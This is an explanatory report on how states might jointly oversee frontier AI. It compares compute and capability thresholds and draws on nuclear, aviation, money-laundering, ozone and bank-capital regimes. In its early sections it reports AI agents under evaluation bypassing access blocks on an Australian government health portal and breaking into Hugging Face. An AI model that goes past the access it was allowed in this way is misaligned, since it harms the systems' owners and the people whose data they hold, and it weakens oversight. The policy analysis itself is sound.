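# International oversight of frontier AI: choosing a regime and keeping its thresholds current

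## What an international regime does, and what a threshold does in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as the field advances. Some governments want to oversee these models jointly, as they already do with civil aviation and nuclear material. A regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which several states oversee one activity. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed an international institution to oversee AI. Norway's prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

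An international regime has to settle which models it covers and when it acts. It usually does this with a threshold, a stated value or condition that triggers a duty, a review or a prohibition once reached. Thresholds are a problem for AI because the technology keeps changing while a number written into a law or treaty stays the same.

The case for international oversight starts with the fact that a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the frontier models that people use nearly everywhere. Harm can occur in a third country that neither trained the model nor had any say in how its developer tested it. That country can ban a product from its own market, but it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory abroad. Even the United States faces this problem. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test every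 frontier model, whatever its origin. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that he did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to hand over their models.

A second argument for a regime is that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement saying so. This argument is weaker than the first, because some of the signatories doubt that anyone can pace the field well and it persuades only a government that already sees a danger. Arab News' *UN chief calls for global coordination on AI risks* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called global coordination "indispensable" and that President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI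 as a "hoax".

Governments that back a regime cite incidents from the summer of 2026 as their motive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that on 18 June an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as searching websites and running code) bypassed the access blocks on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to the article, this happened during what the agent's developer, the US company OpenAI, described as an internal evaluation. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the June incident a clear illustration of why his country is moving to set standards for AI (*Press conference*, 2026).

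### The four jobs of a regime

An international regime may do up to four jobs. It may set standards that developers or states must follow. It may verify that parties are doing what they declared. It may convene states to make decisions when something serious happens. And it may impose consequences on those who break the rules, such as a fine, a ban or the loss of a market.

The Australian case illustrates what each job would change. OpenAI discovered the June breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Prime Minister Albanese said the company sent the notice by email to a public mailbox. A common standard could have set a deadline and an address for such notices. Verification would have let somebody outside the company check whether its list of affected systems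 was complete. Under a convening procedure, Australian and American officials would have met under rules agreed beforehand. Instead, the prime minister raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive himself. A consequence would have penalized the delay. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the same gaps would have existed if the damage had been large.

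Different bodies can do these jobs, so a regime need not do all of them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text of the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, asks for an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not ask for power to impose consequences. A state that controls a large market, for instance, can hold that power instead. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, passing the tests would become a condition of deployment in the US market.

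Some combinations work badly, though. Without verification, penalties fall on whoever declares honestly, and standards depend on trust, which is scarce between rivals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that verification lets countries pursue shared commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them.

Each job also needs some kind of threshold. The threshold determines which models the standards apply to, what an inspector measures, or which event obliges governments to hold a meeting they have promised.

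### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Two kinds of threshold dominate the debate on frontier AI, one set by an amount of computing and the other by a description of what a model can do.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed then corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds)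 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. There is no standard way to count this compute yet. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while the AI Act also counts compute used in later stages to improve the model before release.

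A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving material help with a biological weapon. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises an expert meeting the organisation held with the UK AI Security Institute, uses the term for a capability paired with the safety measures it calls for, and notes that other people mean the capability alone. The difference matters to negotiators because two states may agree that help with a biological weapon should trigger action but disagree completely about what that action should be.

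Training compute is a less direct indicator of harm than capability is. Heim and Koessler describe three links between compute and risk. More training compute tends to go with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each link is only a loose correlation, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. A capability threshold skips the first two links, but it can be applied only once a model exists and someone has tested it.

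### Filter, trigger and limit

What a threshold should measure depends on what happens when a model reaches it. A threshold used as a filter only selects cases for a closer look. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, its staff first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and they are supposed to carry out a thorough study only if it does. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as filters, apart from triggering a few precautions that regulators could later lift. The safety measures a model needs would then depend on the results of capability tests.

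A trigger brings predefined duties into force. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler class this figure as a filter because the duty it brings is itself an assessment, and one number can fairly be called both a trigger and a filter. The threshold in the Norwegian and Finnish proposal is an unusual trigger because it would place the duty on governments, requiring them to meet.

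A limit is a value that nobody may pass. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites proposals for a similar limit on AI, which would bar anyone from developing or deploying a model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposals allow narrow exceptions, such as for a multinational safety consortium or for models with strong evidence of safety.

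A number that works well in one of these uses can fail in another. Suppose a country picks the age of seventy for its drivers. If it uses that age as a filter, everyone who turns seventy takes an eye test. The test is cheap, most people pass it, and it identifies the few whose sight has failed. If the country instead uses seventy as a limit and ends every licence on the seventieth birthday, a great many safe drivers lose their licences. Age is an equally rough guide to eyesight in both cases, but the limit attaches a much heavier consequence to it.

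Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a requirement should be cheaper and easier to reverse when the metric that triggers it is cruder, and that a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold. By that rule, a compute figure that is adequate for deciding whom to question would be a poor basis for a ban unless the drafters set it far higher and left a way to prove a model safe.

### Two errors, and how a threshold goes stale

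A threshold can be over-inclusive, catching cases that do not need oversight, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. In the example of the drivers, the rule is over-inclusive when it makes a seventy-year-old with perfect sight queue for a test, and under-inclusive when it misses a half-blind driver of fifty. A low compute threshold risks over-inclusion and a high one risks under-inclusion. Any choice will produce some of both, because nobody knows exactly how much risk goes with a given amount of compute.

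A compute threshold misses some dangerous systems from the first day. One of the law article's examples of danger from smaller models is MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. It normally steers away from toxicity, but when its users reversed that preference, it needed less than six hours to propose tens of thousands of harmful molecules, some of them already known as chemical agents. A threshold high enough to single out frontier models would miss specialised tools like this, so the regime would need another rule for them.

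Staleness is a different problem. A stale threshold no longer separates the cases it was meant to separate, though it may have done so well when it was written. If medicine one day kept most people's sight sharp until eighty, the eye test at seventy would go stale without any change to the rule. In AI this can happen within a few years. According to the law article, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and by the time of writing more than 200 had. A regulator who chose that figure in 2017 to single out a few exceptional systems would have ended up with a register of mostly ordinary ones.

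That is drift towards over-inclusion. Gains in algorithmic efficiency cause the opposite drift. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a model with that capability falls below a threshold it would once have exceeded. Both drifts can affect the same threshold at once, which is why Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious in which direction a compute threshold should move.

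The harm an error does depends on how the threshold is used. If it is a filter, covering too many models wastes some of the developer's and the regulator's time. Covering too few is worse, because the later and better tests apply only to models the filter catches, and a model it misses may not be checked again. If the threshold is a limit, covering too many models is more serious than it is for a filter, because it stops harmless and perhaps valuable work altogether.

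### Why anyone fixes a number

Numbers have these problems, but a regime without them would have to rely on judgement about which systems it covers. The voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, for example, refers to "the most advanced AI systems", a phrase that every developer and government can read in its own favour. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests using a compute threshold to settle when duties under texts like that one begin.

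A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or from hardware records, while a serious test of capabilities takes specialists and time. Developers can also know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, because companies carefully plan runs that cost millions of dollars and can estimate the compute before they start. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, before the model exists. Because large runs are expensive, the threshold also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for 10^26. Most university departments could not afford either.

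The third advantage is that a number is hard to dispute, which probably matters most between states that distrust each other. A company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. No outside party can confirm in the same way whether a model is "dangerous".

Numbers can also look more objective than they are. Participants in the OECD's meeting observed that setting any threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgement, and that a precise probability can obscure this. They also doubted that anyone could yet set figures like aviation's for AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from and one model has many uses. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

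Most of these advantages depend on the threshold staying the same. A developer can plan a training run around a threshold only if it will not change before the run ends, and two governments can hold each other to it only while both accept the same number. Every revision gives up some of that certainty so that the threshold continues to cover the right models.

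## Choosing the form of an international body

The Norwegian and Finnish proposal lists what an international institution should be able to do but leaves its form open. Its designers must decide which states join, what its staff inspect and what a state loses by staying outside. Governments issued several declarations on AI in the autumn of 2026, and the United States and China agreed to hold bilateral talks, but none of these initiatives settles all three points.

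### What governments had proposed by December 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask United Nations members only to "explore creating" an institution. The Call establishes no agency, specifies no thresholds and makes no test compulsory (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

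Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed at the launch, according to the list on the Finnish president's website. About half of the countries are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. A leader can attend without endorsing the text, so 31 is not a count of signatories.

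The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch list. Britain and France have since started their own initiatives. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser. The signatories promise to work on a common framework for managing risk and a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to assemble a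 regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December.

The US government opposes an international AI regulator. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposite.

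The Trump administration prefers agreements with American companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report on the signing notes that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord gives a country such as Australia no right to see an auditor's findings, even if every company keeps its word.

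Governments' positions do change, however. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety in 2023, according to Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. Fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, some 60 countries, including China, backed a declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). Hoping for another change, the European Union renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in working with Congress but said it would take time.

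When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as saying "in November 2026". In early December it was still unclear whether the exchange had taken place. In remarks reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue" and that the United States expected to exchange testing practices. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not quote him describing any meeting that had already happened.

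The incident channel needs its own threshold. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the June breach of the Australian portal would probably not have qualified. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

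### Four existing regimes

Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests one model. Three others offer useful contrasts: the audits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); the listings of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering; and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

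| Regime | Who joins | What others check | What a state risks by staying out or failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Nearly all states, on unequal terms | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Supplies of nuclear fuel and technology; referral to the Security Council |
| ICAO audits | 193 states | The national aviation regulator | New air routes for its airlines |
| FATF listing | About 40 members, with some 200 jurisdictions committed to the standards | National laws and how well they work | Foreign capital and easy banking links |
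| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Figures that each state reports on itself | Trade with parties in the controlled chemicals |

IAEA inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material against what they find on site, and they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) decide for themselves which civilian sites to open. That arrangement suited a regime meant to stop weapons from spreading to new states. In frontier AI, the laboratories that need inspecting are in the states with the most advanced technology, so a body that gave those states the same exemption would mostly inspect countries without such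 laboratories.

The agency can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the same five states can veto action. The more dependable penalty is losing supplies from exporters. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, has required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. It granted India an exception in 2008, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Losing supplies therefore matters most to a state that wants civilian nuclear power more than it wants a weapon.

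ICAO's auditors check whether a country's government has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but under the Chicago Convention of 1944 a country has to recognise another's certificates only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a bad audit gives other governments grounds to act. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later downgraded the country after its own assessment. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, once Thailand had rebuilt its regulator and begun to recertify its airlines.

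The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 without a treaty. Its recommendations are soft law, meaning agreed standards that bind no one until states write them into their own law. Experts from other governments assess each country's rules and whether they work in practice. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take protective measures against them. Banks abroad then treat customers from a listed country as riskier. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The pressure falls unevenly. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who really owns a company, but it was not grey-listed.

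The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and its parties report their own production and trade. It drew states in by banning imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, a ban the parties later extended to exports. Outsiders that could show they met the limits were still free to trade. Each new party made staying out more expensive, because it removed one more trading partner. The treaty could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early joiners did not have to bear the costs alone. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Scott Barrett, an economist, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success.

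In three of these regimes, the body makes a finding and its members impose the penalty. In the fourth, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty itself specifies which countries the parties may not trade with. An AI regime could work either way, since states control access to their markets, to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. The Montreal Protocol had an easier task in one respect, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, whereas a country that shuts out a leading AI model may have no equally good replacement.

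### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) combines several of these features in a proposal called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI developers. It would audit each state and certify it if its laws and regulator met the standards. Developers would answer only to their national regulator, as airlines do.

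Participating states would penalise uncertified jurisdictions by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from those jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs there. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so that a state could not enjoy the benefits of membership while trading freely with outsiders.

In the case of the Australian health portal, the auditors would have asked whether American law requires a developer to report such a breach, how soon, and whether a regulator has the staff to check the report. They would not have examined OpenAI's servers. If the law or the regulator had fallen short, the United States would have risked losing its certificate, and every American AI company would have had a reason to lobby for a better law.

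This arrangement leaves commercial secrets with national authorities and needs fewer international inspectors than direct checks on laboratories would, but it depends heavily on those authorities. The US aviation regulator was among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, having delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An audit of a regulator's procedures can miss an error in a particular approval. This weakness would be worse for AI, because few states have people who can judge a frontier model.

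The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can identify a drum of refrigerant but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write the software in a car. A ban on direct access to the model, through its website or a cloud service, would be simpler to enforce and would not restrict products made with the model. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could put a sensitive project outside the regime by moving it to its armed forces.

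### A treaty with a condition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such agreements made since 2023 and recommends its own, a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers could work only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and the company's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

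Crossing the compute threshold would thus trigger an audit, and only a bad result could lead to a pause that turned the threshold into a limit. This fits Heim and Koessler's rule for crude measures. A conditional treaty also has a diplomatic advantage, because a government that doubts the danger can sign it expecting that the pause will never come, while a worried government gets a commitment to pause if an audit goes badly.

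But the disagreement would return when an institute had to decide what counts as unacceptable. Suppose that American testers judged a Chinese model too dangerous to develop further. Beijing would suspect them of protecting American companies, and Washington would be just as suspicious of Chinese testers. If each institute ruled only on its own country's companies, its government would press it to let them continue. Mixed teams and published criteria would help, but the treaty would still require states to let a network they do not control stop their most valuable companies. The US government rejected much weaker arrangements in September 2026.

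### Membership, legal force and the choice of body

The case for a small club is that few states matter to the supply of frontier models. A few countries host the developers, and a few more make the chips and the machines used to produce them. Sixteen members, the FATF's original number, can agree on a text more easily than 193, and they can invite others later. The weakness of a club is that most people affected by AI live outside it. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Governments that had no part in writing a standard have less reason to adopt it and may suspect that it exists to keep the technology from them. The Call's signatories anticipated this concern and asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

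A universal body would answer that complaint and include the countries where incidents happen, but it would also give every reluctant government a chance to delay or dilute the text. The FATF and the Montreal Protocol suggest a compromise, in which a core group begins and outsiders find it increasingly worthwhile to follow. The core has to be big enough for this to work, and for AI it would ideally include both the United States and China.

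The absence of the two leading states is the most serious objection to any body founded on the Call. Its signatories have some leverage, since they include the European Commission, whose market the developers want, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a ban on American models would deprive European companies of tools they rely on and would invite retaliation. Even restrictions aimed at a rival meet resistance where a local company bears the cost. The National reports that a new measure to curb China's access to chips is drawing opposition in the Netherlands. A body without the two leading states could still agree on a common format for incident reports, train evaluators and apply one set of tests to any model sold in its members' markets, but it could not observe what happens in a laboratory before release unless the developer or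 its government allowed it.

The choice between soft law and a treaty matters less than it seems, provided that breaches have consequences. Critics of the Paris Call object that breaching it has none. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the text but told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The FATF's recommendations are not binding either, yet governments rewrite their laws to escape its lists. The difference is that the FATF regularly assesses countries and publishes the results, and banks react to them. Soft law is also quicker to agree and to amend.

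A treaty offers more protection against a change of government, a real concern given the American record between 2023 and 2025. It is also harder to obtain, because it binds later governments. The US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the Democratic victory in November did not remove the need for Republican votes. States can also leave treaties, as North Korea did. A treaty is worth the difficulty mainly when a party would make a valuable concession, such as pausing development, only if its rivals were legally bound to do the same.

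Slow negotiation is an objection to both forms, but especially to treaties. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years while AI companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His alternative is worth pursuing anyway, because a state needs working national enforcement before anyone can certify it, but it does less for a country with no such companies on its territory. Negotiations also vary widely in length. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, although they could build on a 1985 framework convention and years of scientific work.

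That experience favours starting from existing bodies, and the Call asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms. For AI these include a UN scientific panel and the national AI safety institutes, which already test models. An existing body has staff, a budget and legal standing, but it also brings its old membership and voting rules. Placing the work inside the UN would give it legitimacy with most states but make American participation less likely under the present administration. A new body could have rules written for the purpose, such as confidential handling of model data and salaries that attract specialists, but states would argue over its location, funding and leadership. In July 2025 China proposed such a body, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Canada wants a "technology stability" board, an idea borrowed from financial regulation.

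Any international body will depend on AI companies for much of its knowledge. This exposes it to capture, in which the firms a regulator oversees come to shape its rules in their own interest. Established developers might press for weak tests, or for tests so expensive that newcomers cannot afford them. Companies have already helped to write the early texts. According to The National, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others launched AI principles at Buckingham Palace in December that they had drawn up themselves, although these are not meant to shape regulation. Their involvement does not prove bad faith, since they know the systems best. A body can reduce the risk of capture by taking its money from states, paying its own evaluators and consulting companies without giving them a vote. Jurisdictional certification puts a national regulator between the companies and the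 international body, but this helps only if the companies have not already captured that regulator.

### Whether regimes need a crisis

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has argued that durable international regimes tend to follow crises. If that is right, governments may have to wait for a disaster before they can reach a strong agreement, and the best use of the time until then is to draft its text.

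The four regimes support the claim only in part. The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech. No nuclear accident prompted it, though memories of Hiroshima and fear of an arms race were major influences. The delegates who founded ICAO in 1944 met during a world war but were planning for the growth of peacetime air travel. The G7 set up the FATF in response to the drug trade, a chronic problem, rather than a single event. The Montreal Protocol seems to fit the claim best, because governments signed it two years after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. But governments had adopted the framework convention two months before that report, and scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when negotiators finished the protocol.

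Crises have a clearer record of strengthening existing regimes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that the IAEA's routine checks had missed, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement giving its inspectors wider access. The FATF took on terrorist financing in October 2001, within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

A crisis can also pass without producing a new regime. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans that autumn, and the convention still has no inspectors. Anyone who studies only the regimes that survive will miss cases like this and overestimate how often crises produce regimes.

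The AI incidents of summer 2026 fit the mixed record. They led to the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, but had not produced a binding international agreement by early December. The damage was small, and a larger incident might change more minds. The FATF could act within weeks in 2001, though, because it already had members, staff and a procedure for changing its rules.

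## Bank capital rules as a model

Bank supervisors also had a standing body when the financial crisis came. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, published new rules in December 2010, just over two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Its standards interest designers of AI regimes because they scale a firm's obligations to the risk it takes, whereas a single threshold only separates the firms above it from those below. Almost every country with international banks has also adopted the standards, although no treaty requires it.

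### How capital absorbs losses

In the simplest case, a bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank that has made loans of 200 and owes its depositors 188 has capital of 12, which belongs to its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the loans are worth 195 and the capital shrinks to 7, but the bank can still repay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay 15, the bank owns 185 and owes 188. Depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money before it runs out, which is how a bank run starts.

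A rule that demands more capital makes a bank raise more of its money from shareholders and less from depositors. The bank can still lend this money out rather than keep it as cash. Shareholders tend to resist such rules because the same profit then has to reward a larger investment. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, point out that this kind of capital absorbs losses instantly, without any decision by a manager or supervisor. They count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970 and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a rich country cost about 35 per cent of a year's GDP over three years. Because banks do not bear most of that cost, governments do not let them decide how much capital to raise.

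### Basel I, II and III

The simplest capital rule is a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, introduced one in 1985 (OCC, 2022). Under such a rule, a bank must hold the same capital against a government bond as against a loan of the same size to a speculative property developer, so a bank seeking higher returns has a reason to sell the bond and lend to the developer.

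The Basel Committee's first accord, Basel I, dealt with this in 1988 by multiplying each of a bank's assets by a factor for its riskiness. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 per cent and company loans 100 per cent, and banks needed capital of at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. A bank with 100 of mortgages and 100 of company loans therefore had 50 + 100 = 150 of risk-weighted assets and needed 12 of capital, which is exactly what the bank in the example above has.

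Basel I still gave banks a reason to hold the riskiest loans within each risk-weight category. A loan of 100 to a solid manufacturer at 5 per cent interest and a loan of 100 to a struggling one at 9 per cent both required 8 of capital. A bank that lent to the struggling manufacturer earned 4 more a year on the same capital, at least until the borrower defaulted.

Basel II, published in 2004 after almost six years of preparation, was meant to match the weights more closely to risk. With their supervisor's approval, banks could make their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Under the most advanced version, as Euromoney's *The History of Bank Capital Requirements* explains, they also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula then turned these estimates into a capital requirement. For a typical company loan of 100, lowering the estimated chance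 of default from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent cut the requirement from about 7.4 to about 5.6. A bank could therefore lower its requirement by lending to safer borrowers or simply by using a more optimistic model.

In the summer of 2007 British regulators approved the internal models that Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, would use to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank concluded that it had surplus capital and raised its dividend by 30 per cent. In September it suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century. More capital might not have saved it, because it ran short of funding before it had lost much on its mortgages. But the approved calculation had made the bank look safer just before it failed.

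According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, a wide range of people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis. They had reason to, because when the Committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical loans in 2013, the banks' models differed enough to move a reported ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points.

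Basel III kept the risk weights and the banks' own models but added cruder rules. One is a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets, whatever their weights, much like the American rule of 1985. Another is the output floor, agreed in 2017, which prevents the weighted total from a bank's own models from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* called the floor perhaps the most contentious piece of the package. If the example bank's models put its weighted assets at 60 while the standard weights give 150, the floor raises the total to 108.75.

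| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 8% of 150 | 12 |
| The bank's own models | 8% of 60 | 4.8 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of 200 | 6 |
| Output floor | 8% of 108.75 (72.5% of 150) | 8.7 |

A bank that uses its own models must meet the highest of the last three figures, so it needs 8.7. It still gains from using them, but much less than before.

Basel III also added a countercyclical buffer. Regulators can demand up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and release it in a downturn. They use the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of private debt to national income has risen above its long-run trend, as a guide rather than a binding rule. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the Bank of England cut the buffer rate from 1 per cent to zero so that banks could absorb losses and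 keep lending.

### Rules without a treaty

The central bank governors of ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, had disrupted foreign exchange markets. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, it has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to apply the standards to their internationally active banks through their own legislation or regulations, and they can set stricter rules.

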